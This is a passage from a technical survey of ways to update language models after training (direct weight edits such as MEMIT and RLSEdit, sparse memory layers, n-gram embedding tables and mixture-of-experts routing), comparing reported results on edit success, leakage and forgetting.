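where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits and $I$ is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small. In the example above, suppose AlphaEdit treats the first direction as used and the second as free. The new key then gives $(2, 1)$ and the old key $(1, 0)$ still gives exactly $(1, 0)$. But $(0, 1)$ now gives $(1, 1)$, since nothing protects it.

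In a real model, the old keys have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so the operator has to choose a cut-off below which a direction counts as free. Raising the cut-off leaves more room for new facts but exposes more old knowledge to change.

Wang and colleagues' own method, RLSEdit, has no absolute constraints. After $t$ batches of edits, it looks for the matrix that minimises

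$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|WK_i - V_i\|^2 + \lambda^2\|W - W_0\|^2 + \mu^2\|WK_0 - V_0\|^2$$

The first term is the error on every edit so far, where $V_i$ contains the target values for batch $i$. The second penalises distance from the original matrix $W_0$, and the third penalises changes to the outputs for a chosen set of old keys $K_0$. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the penalties.

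This is a least-squares problem, and RLSEdit does not have to solve it from scratch for each batch. It keeps a running matrix, which starts at $S_0 = \lambda^2I + \mu^2K_0K_0^\top$, and updates it along with the weights:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + K_tK_t^\top, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + R_tK_t^\top S_t^{-1}$$

Each step is MEMIT's formula with $S_{t-1}$ in place of $C$. Because $S$ includes the keys of all earlier edits, later edits avoid disturbing those edits. A standard identity updates the inverse of $S$ directly, so the computation per edit does not grow with the number of earlier edits. Wang and colleagues measured updates 1.37 to 1.79 times faster than AlphaEdit's.

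### What survives thousands of edits

Researchers usually test edits on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. They use false ones because a model may already know a true one. There are three main scores:

- **Success** is the share of edited prompts on which the model now gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- **Paraphrase** is the same share for reworded prompts.
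- **Locality** is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects, to which the old answer still applies, on which the model still prefers it.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested ROME on 7,500 statements with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, and ROME did well on both paraphrases and neighbouring prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on every edit to GPT-J but got nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts wrong.

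Edits made one after another damage a model much more than a single batch does. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time. Locality fell steadily, although MEMIT lost only about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, tracked the norm of the edited weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) in Llama 2 7B. With ROME, the norm rose from 117 to 269 after 100 edits. With MEMIT, it was only 122 after 100 edits, but reached 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. A test after the first 100 MEMIT edits would not have revealed the later growth. Li and Chu also found that they could discard 80% of the entries in the weight change from a batch of edits without making the edits worse. Discarding them slowed the decline over many edits but did not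 stop it.

Wang and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, with 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table gives their scores, in percent, after the last batch.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: success / paraphrase / locality | Qwen2.5-7B: success / paraphrase / locality |
|---|---|---|
| RLSEdit | 89.9 / 72.8 / 60.6 | 94.5 / 68.6 / 73.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 / 58.3 / 51.8 | 94.1 / 70.3 / 75.3 |
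| MEMIT | 49.7 / 49.2 / 51.5 | 53.1 / 51.4 / 51.5 |
| ROME | 47.6 / 48.5 / 52.5 | 35.7 / 37.2 / 65.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.8 / 64.5 / 39.7 | 65.7 / 56.5 / 45.2 |

Each score compares two possible answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would get about 50%. MEMIT's scores are what one would expect from such a model. RLSEdit's locality of 60.6% on Llama is also low, given that Usama and Qadir measured 85% on similar models before editing. AlphaEdit is as good as RLSEdit on Qwen but far behind it on Llama, so an operator can't assume that an editor that works on one model will work on another.

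Scores on early edits were lower than the overall scores. On Llama, RLSEdit's success rate on the first 500 edits had fallen to 71.2% by the end, and its paraphrase score to 60.5%. The other methods scored lower still. Llama kept its general abilities for about 8,000 edits with AlphaEdit and then lost them quickly, while with RLSEdit it kept them throughout.

The reason RLSEdit did so much better than MEMIT is unclear. The sequential version of MEMIT that Wang and colleagues describe also includes the keys of earlier edits and, as written, is the same update as RLSEdit with $\lambda = \mu = 1$. If they ran it in that form, the gap must come from the strength of the penalties or other implementation details. The guarantees they prove for RLSEdit apply to one matrix at a time, and small errors in a matrix can still change the whole model's output.

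### What the usual scores miss

A model can pass all three tests without learning the new fact the way a person would. The Acme edit changes the value for the key that "Acme" produces. A prompt that starts with "Patel is the head of" produces a different key, whose value the edit was not designed to change. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* acknowledges this limitation, noting that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

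Changing one fact usually changes others too. If the prime minister changes, so does the answer to "Who is the spouse of the British prime minister?" Cohen and colleagues call these ripple effects and built the RippleEdits benchmark to test for them. It also checks whether an edited model can still answer questions it could answer before the edit. Another benchmark, MQuAKE, tests edited models on questions that require several steps of reasoning from an edited fact.

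In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared MEMIT on these benchmarks with three alternatives: a LoRA adapter, a prompt containing the new facts, and retrieval of the four most relevant facts for each question. They tested each method on 16 edits at a time.

The ranking of the four editing methods depended on how the answers were scored. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT ranked first, with 86.6%, when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, and last, with 31.2%, when each token of the new answer had to be the model's top choice. The first, more lenient score counts an edit as a success even if the model would give a third answer.

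On MQuAKE, where an answer counted as correct if the generated text contained the right words, retrieval scored 21.3%, facts in the prompt 19.8%, MEMIT 15.3% and LoRA 13.3%, compared with 5.0% for the unedited model. All four methods therefore failed on most questions that required reasoning from a new fact.

On RippleEdits, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% under the same marking method, higher than every editor. Part of the reason may be that editing has not removed any of its knowledge. But marking by text search is also unreliable. One answer to the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" was marked correct because it mentioned that he was born in Rome, although it never said that he worked there. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that longer answers produced more of these false matches.

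GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are old and small, and newer models are probably much better at using facts in a prompt. That would favour retrieval and prompting over direct edits, though Pohl and colleagues did not test it.

### How far edits leak

Locality scores test edits on hand-picked neighbours, but users can ask a deployed model about any topic. Usama and Qadir wrote 400 false CounterFact statements into two models and measured leakage on questions from eleven domains. Only paraphrases of the edited facts were in scope, so a changed answer about a neighbouring subject counted as leakage. Some of the LoRA runs used anchoring, which penalises departures from the unedited model's outputs on ordinary prompts.

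In the table, "intended change" is the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the new answer to a paraphrase. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B first, then Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Intended change | Leakage | Neighbouring prompts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, false facts only | 71.4 / 85.7 | 98.1% / 81.3% | 91.7% / 86.4% |
| LoRA, false facts only, anchored | 71.0 / 86.1 | 5.3% / 7.3% | 89.4% / 90.3% |
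| LoRA, 400 true facts added | 29.3 / 45.9 | 12.1% / 32.1% | 30.3% / 48.3% |
| LoRA, 400 true facts added, anchored | 25.1 / 50.2 | 2.8% / 5.7% | 29.8% / 42.3% |
| MEMIT | 56.0 / 69.1 | 2.4% / 14.2% | 3.9% / 16.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 56.8 / 62.5 | 3.6% / 18.2% | 4.4% / 23.3% |

The adapter trained only on 400 false facts learned a simpler rule, to avoid the incumbent's answer everywhere, because every training target contradicted the incumbent's answer. Qwen's accuracy outside the scope fell to 7.6%, well below the 28.6% expected from guessing. Adding true facts to the training data removed this rule on Qwen and weakened it on Llama, but it also made the intended edits much weaker.

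Average leakage was low with anchoring, but the adapter still changed about 90% of the answers about neighbouring subjects. These prompts made up only 3.6% of the test questions, so changing nearly all of their answers added little more than 3 points to the average. An operator who cares about a small group of inputs needs to test that group separately.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit affected the neighbours far less, but they leaked several times more on Llama than on Qwen. For MEMIT, part of the cause was the weight on $C$. When Usama and Qadir quadrupled it on Llama, leakage fell from 14.2% to 7.7%, and the intended change rose from 69.1 to 73.4 points. So the trade-off in the two-dimensional example does not always hold in a full model, and the weight is worth tuning for each model. Usama and Qadir report only one setting of AlphaEdit, so 18.2% may not be its best result.

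These edits also looked better on the standard tests than in use. MEMIT and AlphaEdit had success rates of 99.8–100% when the models completed plain text. When the same models answered the edited prompts as multiple-choice questions in a chat format, they chose the new answer 77–90% of the time. These figures come from a single batch of 400 edits, so they are weak evidence about leakage after a long sequence of edits.

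### When a direct edit is worth using

Direct edits look most useful for a modest number of self-contained corrections about named people, companies or places. They suit a model that runs without a searchable database, as on a phone, or a service with no room in the prompt for corrections. For these corrections, they currently seem better than an adapter, since MEMIT made large intended changes to both models and disturbed far fewer neighbouring facts than the LoRA runs did.

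Retrieval is usually the better choice for facts that change often or have many consequences. It did better than MEMIT on MQuAKE, and the operator can correct or delete an entry without changing the weights. Adapters remain the natural choice for skills, tone and general rules. A rule such as "File technology stories under business" has no single subject whose key an editing method could look up.

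An operator with a long list of corrections can keep the original weights and, whenever the list changes, write the whole list into a fresh copy as one batch. At the speed reported for LLaMA, 1,000 facts would take about 22 minutes. Rebuilding the model this way avoids the build-up of sequential edits, and the operator can remove a correction by leaving it out of the next batch. The operator still has to test each rebuilt model. Other methods, such as SERAC and WISE, leave the original weights unchanged and route questions about edited facts to a separate component.

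## Memory layers and embedding tables

Direct edits disturb other facts because the model uses the edited matrices for every input. Memory layers and embedding tables instead keep their parameters in separate rows, and the model reads only a few rows for each input. Changing a row has no effect on inputs for which the model doesn't read that row.

### How a memory layer works

A memory layer replaces a feed-forward block or sits beside one. It has a large table of slots, each with a trained key and a trained value, and it handles each token in four steps.

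1. It multiplies the token's current vector by a matrix to get a query, $q$.
2. It scores each slot $i$ by the dot product of the query and the slot's key, $q^\top k_i$.
3. It keeps the few slots with the highest scores, a set called $I$, and ignores the rest.
4. It turns the scores in $I$ into weights that add up to 1 and averages the values with those weights:

$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j \in I} \exp(q^\top k_j)}$$

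The layer then rescales each entry of $y$ by an amount that depends on the input, and multiplies the result by a final matrix.

Suppose the query is $(1, 2)$ and the table has four slots, of which the layer keeps two.

| Slot | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.27 | (0, 10) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (5, 5) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −2 | 0 | (−10, 0) |

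The average is $(7.3, 2.7)$. Doubling slot 2's value changes it to $(7.3, 5.4)$, but changing the values in slots 3 and 4 doesn't affect it. Training on this input can't change those two values, because their gradient is zero. Changing a key is riskier because it can change which slots are averaged. If slot 3's score rose above 2, slot 3 would replace slot 2.

Real tables are much larger. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a million slots and four parallel lookups, each of which picks 32 slots. A token therefore reads at most 128 slots, or about 0.013% of the table.

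Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow, so memory layers usually build their keys from two halves. With 1,000 options for each half, there are a million possible keys. A slot's score is the sum of the scores of its two halves, so the layer needs only 2,000 half-length comparisons. Changing one half-key would affect all 1,000 slots that share it, which is another reason to keep the keys fixed during an update.

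### Training only the distinctive slots

Reading only a few slots at a time is not enough to prevent forgetting. Lin and colleagues found that the model still forgot when they trained every slot it read while processing the new data. Some slots probably serve general purposes, such as predicting grammar, and the model reads them for a great deal of ordinary text. Their method, sparse memory finetuning, selects slots to train that the model reads much more often for the new data than for ordinary text.

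They first ran the model on 1,000 batches of general training text and recorded which slots each batch read. For each new training batch, they then scored every slot with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most distinctive of a document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{|B_i| + 1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch reads slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $|B_i|$ is the number of those that read slot $i$ at least once.

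Suppose the new batch involves 10,000 reads. Slot A gets 200 reads, but it is also read in 990 of the 1,000 background batches, so its score is $0.02 \times \log(1001/991) = 0.0002$. Slot B gets 50 reads, but it is read in only 4 background batches, so its score is $0.005 \times \log(1001/5) = 0.026$. Slot B ranks far higher, although it gets fewer reads in the new batch. The method trains the values of the top $t$ slots, freezes everything else and ranks the slots again for the next batch.

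Lin and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a memory layer in place of the feed-forward block in layer 12 of 22. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of a single fact, and $t$ was 500. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions outside the training data, and measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

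These percentages are falls from a low starting score. Comparison runs with learning rates too low to teach the model anything scored about 0.14 on NaturalQuestions, so the largest fall was about 0.12. The methods also used different optimisers. When the comparison methods switched to the optimiser used for sparse memory finetuning, they forgot less but also learned less, and they still forgot more than sparse memory finetuning did.

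Lin and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the LoRA rank and the number of trained slots, and their method gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, so the result doesn't depend on a single learning rate for each method.

In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with $t$ at 10,000. All three methods could reach the same accuracy on questions about the passages, but the model forgot much less with sparse memory finetuning.

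Ranking slots only by how often the model read them on the new batch, without comparing against background text, caused more forgetting, and the difference grew when only 50 slots were trained per batch. Using the trivia questions themselves as the background also caused more forgetting. An operator should therefore draw the background from the kinds of input that the update must not affect.

### A test on a small open model

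In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model without memory layers. They put memory layers with 16,384 slots each into three of its layers, then trained the memory layers on 50,000 chat responses to give them sensible starting values. The main training used 60,000 four-option medical exam questions and changed at most 512 slots per memory layer at each step.

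They either replaced the feed-forward block with the memory layer or added the memory layer's output, multiplied by a scale that started at 0.01, to the block's output. In some runs, the scale was trainable during the main training. They compared TF-IDF with their own rule based on KL divergence. This rule scores a slot by $p \log(p/p_{\text{bg}})$, where $p$ is the slot's share of reads in the new batch and $p_{\text{bg}}$ is its share in the background.

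The table shows their results, with the standard deviation across random seeds. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text (lower is better), and the last column shows factual recall.

| Method | Medical questions (%) | Perplexity | Trivia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 ± 0.2 | 13.15 ± 0.00 | 25.6 ± 0.1 |
| Replaced block, KL | 35.4 ± 1.0 | 16.58 ± 0.05 | 17.9 ± 1.7 |
| Replaced block, TF-IDF | 35.5 ± 1.0 | 16.50 ± 0.11 | 20.7 ± 0.5 |
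| Added memory, KL | 36.9 ± 0.6 | 12.72 ± 0.04 | 25.2 ± 1.6 |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6 ± 0.3 | 12.77 ± 0.03 | 25.5 ± 0.4 |
| Added memory, trained scale, KL | 37.8 ± 0.1 | 13.14 ± 0.07 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| Added memory, trained scale, TF-IDF | 36.9 ± 1.0 | 13.46 ± 0.47 | 24.5 ± 1.3 |
| LoRA | 39.0 ± 1.1 | 15.47 ± 0.07 | 19.3 ± 1.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 ± 0.6 | 18.91 ± 0.22 | 16.3 ± 0.3 |

Replacing the existing blocks did a lot of damage. Lin and colleagues avoided this because their model had its memory layer from the start of training. Adding memory while keeping the existing blocks worked better. With the KL rule, the model gained 2.5 points on the medical questions and lost almost nothing elsewhere.

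This confirms that sparse memory updates can teach a small model something with little forgetting, but not that they cause less forgetting than LoRA for the same amount of learning. The model learned about twice as much with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, each run at a single learning rate, and it might have forgotten just as little if LoRA training had stopped after a gain of 2.5 points. With Lin and colleagues' TF-IDF rule, the model gained only 0.2 points unless the scale was also trained. Perplexity may have fallen below the original model's because of the preliminary chat training, whose effect the experiment didn't separate from that of the sparse updates.

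Gupta and colleagues also used only one model and one subject, with 1,000 examples for each test. They didn't test coding, instruction following, multi-step reasoning or the effects of a series of separate updates.

An update that is sparse at each step can still change most of the table. The main training took 11,250 steps, with 16 questions per step. If the 512 slot choices at each step were spread evenly, training would have changed every slot about 350 times. An operator who wants a short list of changed slots has to limit the slots for the whole update, not just for each step.

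### What one row of an embedding table does

An ordinary embedding table is a simpler kind of lookup, but it is a poor place to correct a fact because the model reads the same row wherever a token appears. If an operator changes the row for "Jordan", the change affects sentences about the country, the river and the basketball player. Names often have no row of their own. A model might split "Acme" into "Ac" and "me", and the row for "me" may also serve many unrelated words.

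Models also use an output table to choose the next token. The score for token $t$ is $u_t^\top h$, where $u_t$ is the token's row in the output table and $h$ is the model's final vector. The model computes this score at every position in every text, so a change to one output row can affect text that doesn't contain the token.

Some models save space by using the same embedding table for input and output. Changing a token's row then affects both how the model reads that token and how likely the model is to produce it. For example, a change that raises a token's score by 1 at some position multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.54 and every other token becomes less likely. With separate tables, an operator can change the input row without affecting output scores, at least on text that doesn't contain the token.

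An operator can also add tokens, for example to give a new product its own name, and train only the new rows. The existing rows stay the same, but the model can still behave differently on old inputs. If the new token's spelling already occurs in ordinary text, the model will use the new row there instead of the rows for the familiar pieces. Choosing a spelling that never occurs by accident avoids this. If the new token has an output row, it also takes some probability from the other tokens, unless the operator blocks it from the output. A single new row only gives the frozen network one more vector to interpret, so it is better suited to marking a name or a style than to teaching a skill.

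### Larger tables for tokens and short phrases

Some newer models have much larger lookup tables. Google's Gemma 3n has an extra embedding table for each layer. *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of the matrices in some feed-forward blocks with a table that has a row for each token. The paper shows that exchanging rows can change what the model writes. When the prompt contains "Spain" but the model uses the rows for "Germany", it names Berlin as the capital. The paper gives examples but no success rates or measurements of side effects. The exchange also makes the model treat Spain as Germany in general, which is a much broader change than correcting one fact.

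*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, DeepSeek's system for looking up short runs of tokens, known as n-grams. At each position, the model takes the last few tokens, such as the pair "of Acme", and converts them into a row number in a table with a fixed formula called a hash. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 16 billion possible pairs, so different n-grams sometimes have to share a row. Engram reduces this problem by using several hashes, each with its own table, since n-grams that share a row in one table will probably have different rows in the others. A gate then compares the retrieved content with the context and scales that content down if it doesn't fit.

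The row numbers depend only on the text, so a server can fetch the rows before it needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics processor, which slowed the model by less than 3%.

Some models already use this kind of table. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models with related designs.

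### Editing n-gram tables after training

At least two groups have edited n-gram tables after training. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) stored facts about individual users in small models (up to 1.22 billion parameters) trained for the purpose. To store "My doctor is Patel", the method finds the roughly 16 rows that the model reads at the end of "My doctor is" and adjusts them until the model answers "Patel". A hundred facts take up about 88 KB, compared with 14.2 MB for a LoRA adapter.

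The edits raised prediction error on unrelated text by only 0.00005 bits per byte, compared with 1.78 for LoRA. That LoRA result is unusually bad, and Li found much less visible harm from per-user adapters on larger models trained to follow instructions. In the sentences Li examined, the edit changed nothing outside the trigger position, but in a longer text, attention in later layers can carry the change to the words that follow.

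An edit of this kind applies only to the words it was written for, so the model missed rewordings that ended in different tokens unless Li wrote the fact into the rows for each expected wording. The model correctly answered only 12.9% of questions that required combining two facts, such as "My doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex". The figure was 90.6% when the question ended in the same words as the second fact. Recall also fell as facts accumulated, to 35% with 1,000 facts for one user.

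EngramEdit addresses the problem of rewording directly. It asks the model for several wordings of the fact and finds one change to the looked-up content that produces the new answer for all of them. It then spreads this change over the rows that those wordings read:

$$U = (A^\top A + \Lambda)^{-1} A^\top B$$

Each row of $A$ stands for one wording and each column for one n-gram, with a 1 where the model looks up that n-gram when processing the wording. $B$ holds the target changes, and $U$ holds the resulting change for each n-gram. The penalties in $\Lambda$ are larger for short or common n-grams, which the model is more likely to look up when processing other text.

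Suppose a single wording uses the rows for a rare n-gram, with penalty 0.1, and a common one, with penalty 10. The rare n-gram's row then supplies 90% of the wanted change and the common one's supplies 0.9%, while the remaining 9% is not made. MEMIT uses the same kind of penalised least squares, but its penalties apply to directions in a matrix instead of separate rows.

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, an existing model with an n-gram table. The scores below are percentages and broadly correspond to the success, paraphrase and locality scores used for direct edits.

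| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit, which edits the experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning only the rows read at the subject's name | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. When the model wrote out its reasoning, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative on MQuAKE's multi-step questions. Writing an intermediate answer such as "Patel" puts that name into the text, where it can trigger the next lookup. This may be why chaining worked better here than in Li's tests.

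These results are strong, but they come from one model, and the locality score is based only on CounterFact prompts about subjects other than the one edited. Like ROME, EngramEdit makes its change at the subject's name, so an edit can also affect the subject's other properties. It has a penalty similar to ROME's to limit this, but an operator should still test other facts about the subject of each edit.

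### Recording what changed and putting it back

An operator can compare two versions of a table and list exactly which rows an update changed. They can also list the rows that each input reads. This requires only the text for an n-gram table, but for a memory layer they have to run the model and save the slot numbers.

Comparing the two lists before release shows which past conversations the update could affect. If the model read none of the changed rows while processing a conversation and generating its replies, the updated model would give the same replies, apart from numerical noise or different random choices. The operator can skip those conversations and test the others. This works only if the update left everything else unchanged, including the keys and the output table.

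The check is less informative when the model did read a changed row during a conversation, because the row may have had little influence. Cai and colleagues report that over 92% of new errors on unrelated questions involved updated rows, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often correct answers involved them too. Disabling changes gives better evidence of their influence. When Cai and colleagues disabled the changes for one fact, the model nearly always lost that edit, whereas disabling the same number of randomly chosen changes made no difference.

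An operator who has saved the old rows can restore them exactly. For every request, Li's server saves the original rows, writes in the user's rows, runs the model and puts the originals back. This adds a few milliseconds at most to the time it takes to run the model. In Lin and colleagues' set-up, saving 500 slots would take about 1 MB at 16 bits per number.

Updates are harder to undo when they share rows. If two updates have changed the same row, restoring the original row removes both changes, and subtracting only the first leaves an untested value, as it does with any other weights. Overlaps are easy to find by comparing the rows each update changed. At one training step per fact, the 1,000 facts in Lin and colleagues' experiment could have changed up to half of the million slots.

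### Skills, and models without a table

Nearly all the evidence for row-level updates concerns facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today, and that they have yet to test skills such as coding. Li separated facts from skills by storing each user's facts in rows and training one LoRA adapter for all users on how to reason with such facts. With the rows and the shared adapter together, the model answered 44% of indirect questions in one set of runs, compared with 6% when each user had a separate adapter. But the shared adapter, unlike the rows, acts on every input, and it increased prediction error on unrelated text by 0.39 bits per byte.

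An operator whose model has no such table can add one, as Gupta and colleagues did, increasing their model's parameter count by about 10%. In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) added an n-gram table to frozen Qwen3 models and trained the table on a single subject. They flagged each row used in training, and the model ignores a lookup unless all of its rows are flagged. Even so, 26–28% of tokens in text on other subjects activated the table, because subjects share many phrases and hashes collide.

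The gate kept the effect small but did not remove it. After training on news topics, the model's accuracy on medical questions fell only from 53.65% to 53.60%, but 3.80% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.75% from wrong to right. Hou and Wang report that 7.55% of predictions changed, which is the sum of those two figures. Their total therefore seems to leave out wrong answers that changed to different wrong answers, so the true leakage may have been higher.

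An adapter can also serve as a memory, with each row of a LoRA's $A$ matrix as a key and the matching column of $B$ as its value. In *Little By Little*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues add a few such pairs for each new task, freeze the old ones and use only the pairs whose keys best match the input. After ten image-recognition tasks, their method averaged 80.9% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for the best alternative. Freezing old pairs preserves their contents, but a new pair can still displace an old one if its key matches the input better.

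## Routing networks

A memory layer picks a few rows of a table for each token. A router makes the same kind of choice among larger components, such as experts, adapters or whole models. Operators can use a router to keep an update from affecting inputs outside its scope. But a very small change can also send an input to a different component.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router holds one vector $e_j$ for each expert $j$. The layer handles a token's vector $x$ in three steps.

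1. The router scores every expert by a dot product, $s_j = e_j^\top x$.
2. It keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores, a set called $S$, and ignores the rest.
3. It turns the scores in $S$ into weights that add up to 1. The layer runs those experts and adds up their outputs $E_j(x)$ with these weights:

$$y = \sum_{j \in S} g_j\,E_j(x), \qquad g_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{l \in S} \exp(s_l)}$$

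GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, uses 4 of 32 experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128.

Suppose a layer keeps only the highest-scoring of three experts, and they score 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, so it uses expert 1. If an update raises expert 2's score by 0.05, the output doesn't change. If the update raises it by 0.2, to 2.1, the layer switches to expert 2. An edit to an earlier layer can cause this switch without changing the router, because it changes $x$ and therefore the scores.

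Keeping more experts makes the switch less abrupt. With two experts, the same shift only changes the weights from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52, and expert 3's score would have to rise by more than 1.4 for it to be chosen. When a layer keeps $K$ experts, the one closest to dropping out has the lowest weight of those chosen, which is at most $1/K$ of the total, or an eighth if the layer keeps eight.

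### Changing the router or adding an expert

An operator can train the router and freeze everything else. This changes few parameters. With 128 experts and vectors of length 2,048, a router has 262,144 parameters, while a single expert may have several million. Training the router only changes which experts the model uses. It may help if the model rarely picks an expert that already handles the task well, but it can't supply a fact that no expert produces, such as the name of a new chief executive.

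Changing one expert's vector changes that expert's score on nearly every input. To raise expert 2's score by 0.2 on a particular input $x_*$, the operator can add $0.2\,x_*/\|x_*\|^2$ to $e_2$. This also raises expert 2's score by 0.06 on any input of the same length that has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to $x_*$. The increase matters little for most inputs, but the router will now select expert 2 wherever its score was less than 0.06 below the cut-off.

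The operator can also add an expert, with a new vector in the router. If everything else stays frozen, the layer's output is exactly the same for any token not routed to the new expert. But it is hard to keep ordinary inputs from being routed there. A vector of zeros gives a score of 0, which is higher than any negative score, so the new expert can still be selected. Starting from a copy of an existing expert can also displace another expert. If the layer keeps two experts and the operator copies expert 1 in the example above, the original and the copy both score 2.0 and take both places, so expert 2 drops out. The operator therefore has to train the new vector on ordinary inputs as well as the intended ones, or block the new expert unless a separate check allows it.

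### Editing experts without changing the routing

Correcting a fact in a mixture-of-experts model usually means editing the experts. Editing methods for ordinary models could change each expert's second feed-forward matrix, but the routing weights $g_j$ complicate the calculation. Suppose an expert has a weight of 0.2 on the edited prompt. If the operator edits only that expert, its output has to change by 5 units to move the layer's output by 1. On another prompt that produces the same key but gives this expert a weight of 0.6, the same edit moves the layer's output by 3.

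The edit also changes the vectors that later routers receive, so those routers may pick different experts. To prevent this, *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies AlphaEdit's protection to each expert separately, using the keys that a sample of ordinary prompts produces in that expert. The experts' outputs on those prompts then stay almost the same, and so do the inputs to later routers. The method spreads each edit over the experts that the prompt activates. It solves for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, and 6 to 10 passes are usually enough.

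Gu and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured how much routing changed in later layers. For each prompt, they divided the number of experts selected both before and after the edits by the number selected at either time. The table gives the average of this ratio, in percent, for prompts about unedited facts.

| Method | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–40 |
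|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA (a variant of LoRA) | 16.4 | 23.8 | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 24.7 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change | 48.8 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| UnKE (another editing method) | 49.9 | 41.9 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit without the protection for ordinary prompts | 73.6 | 73.1 | 73.5 |
| MoEEdit | 87.0 | 88.6 | 90.2 |

Replacing one of eight experts lowers this score from 100% to 78%, so MoEEdit's average of about 88% corresponds to roughly one replacement for every two selections. Ordinary fine-tuning replaced more than half of the experts. The methods are not quite evenly matched, because MoEEdit could change five layers and the others only layer 7. Comparing versions with and without the protection gives better evidence, because both use the same editing method. The protection adds about 15 points. The unedited prompts also came from CounterFact, so these figures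 don't measure how much routing changes on code or long conversations.

MoEEdit is slow because it works through the experts one by one. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, MoTE. With 128 experts and keys of length 768, solving for all the experts at once normally means inverting a matrix with 98,304 rows. MoTE rearranges the calculation so that, for a batch of 50 edits, the matrix has only 50 rows. It also limits the edit to directions that the experts' existing matrices share, solves the problem only for the last edited layer, and applies scaled-down versions of the solution to earlier layers.

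The table shows their results after 1,000 CounterFact edits. The three scores are success, paraphrase and locality, in percent.

| Model | MoEEdit | Time | MoTE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97.9 / 86.5 / 83.5 | 477 s | 97.0 / 82.6 / 79.6 | 77 s |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.9 / 38.8 / 80.9 | 469 s | 94.6 / 37.6 / 81.9 | 89 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93.4 / 78.6 / 78.0 | 717 s | 89.2 / 68.4 / 75.3 | 113 s |

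The times exclude the search for each fact's target value, which both methods need, so the difference in total time is smaller. On the two Qwen models, MoTE saved about 7 and 10 minutes on 1,000 facts but scored about 4 and 10 points lower on paraphrases. For an operator who releases updates every few hours, the time saved probably doesn't justify the lower scores.

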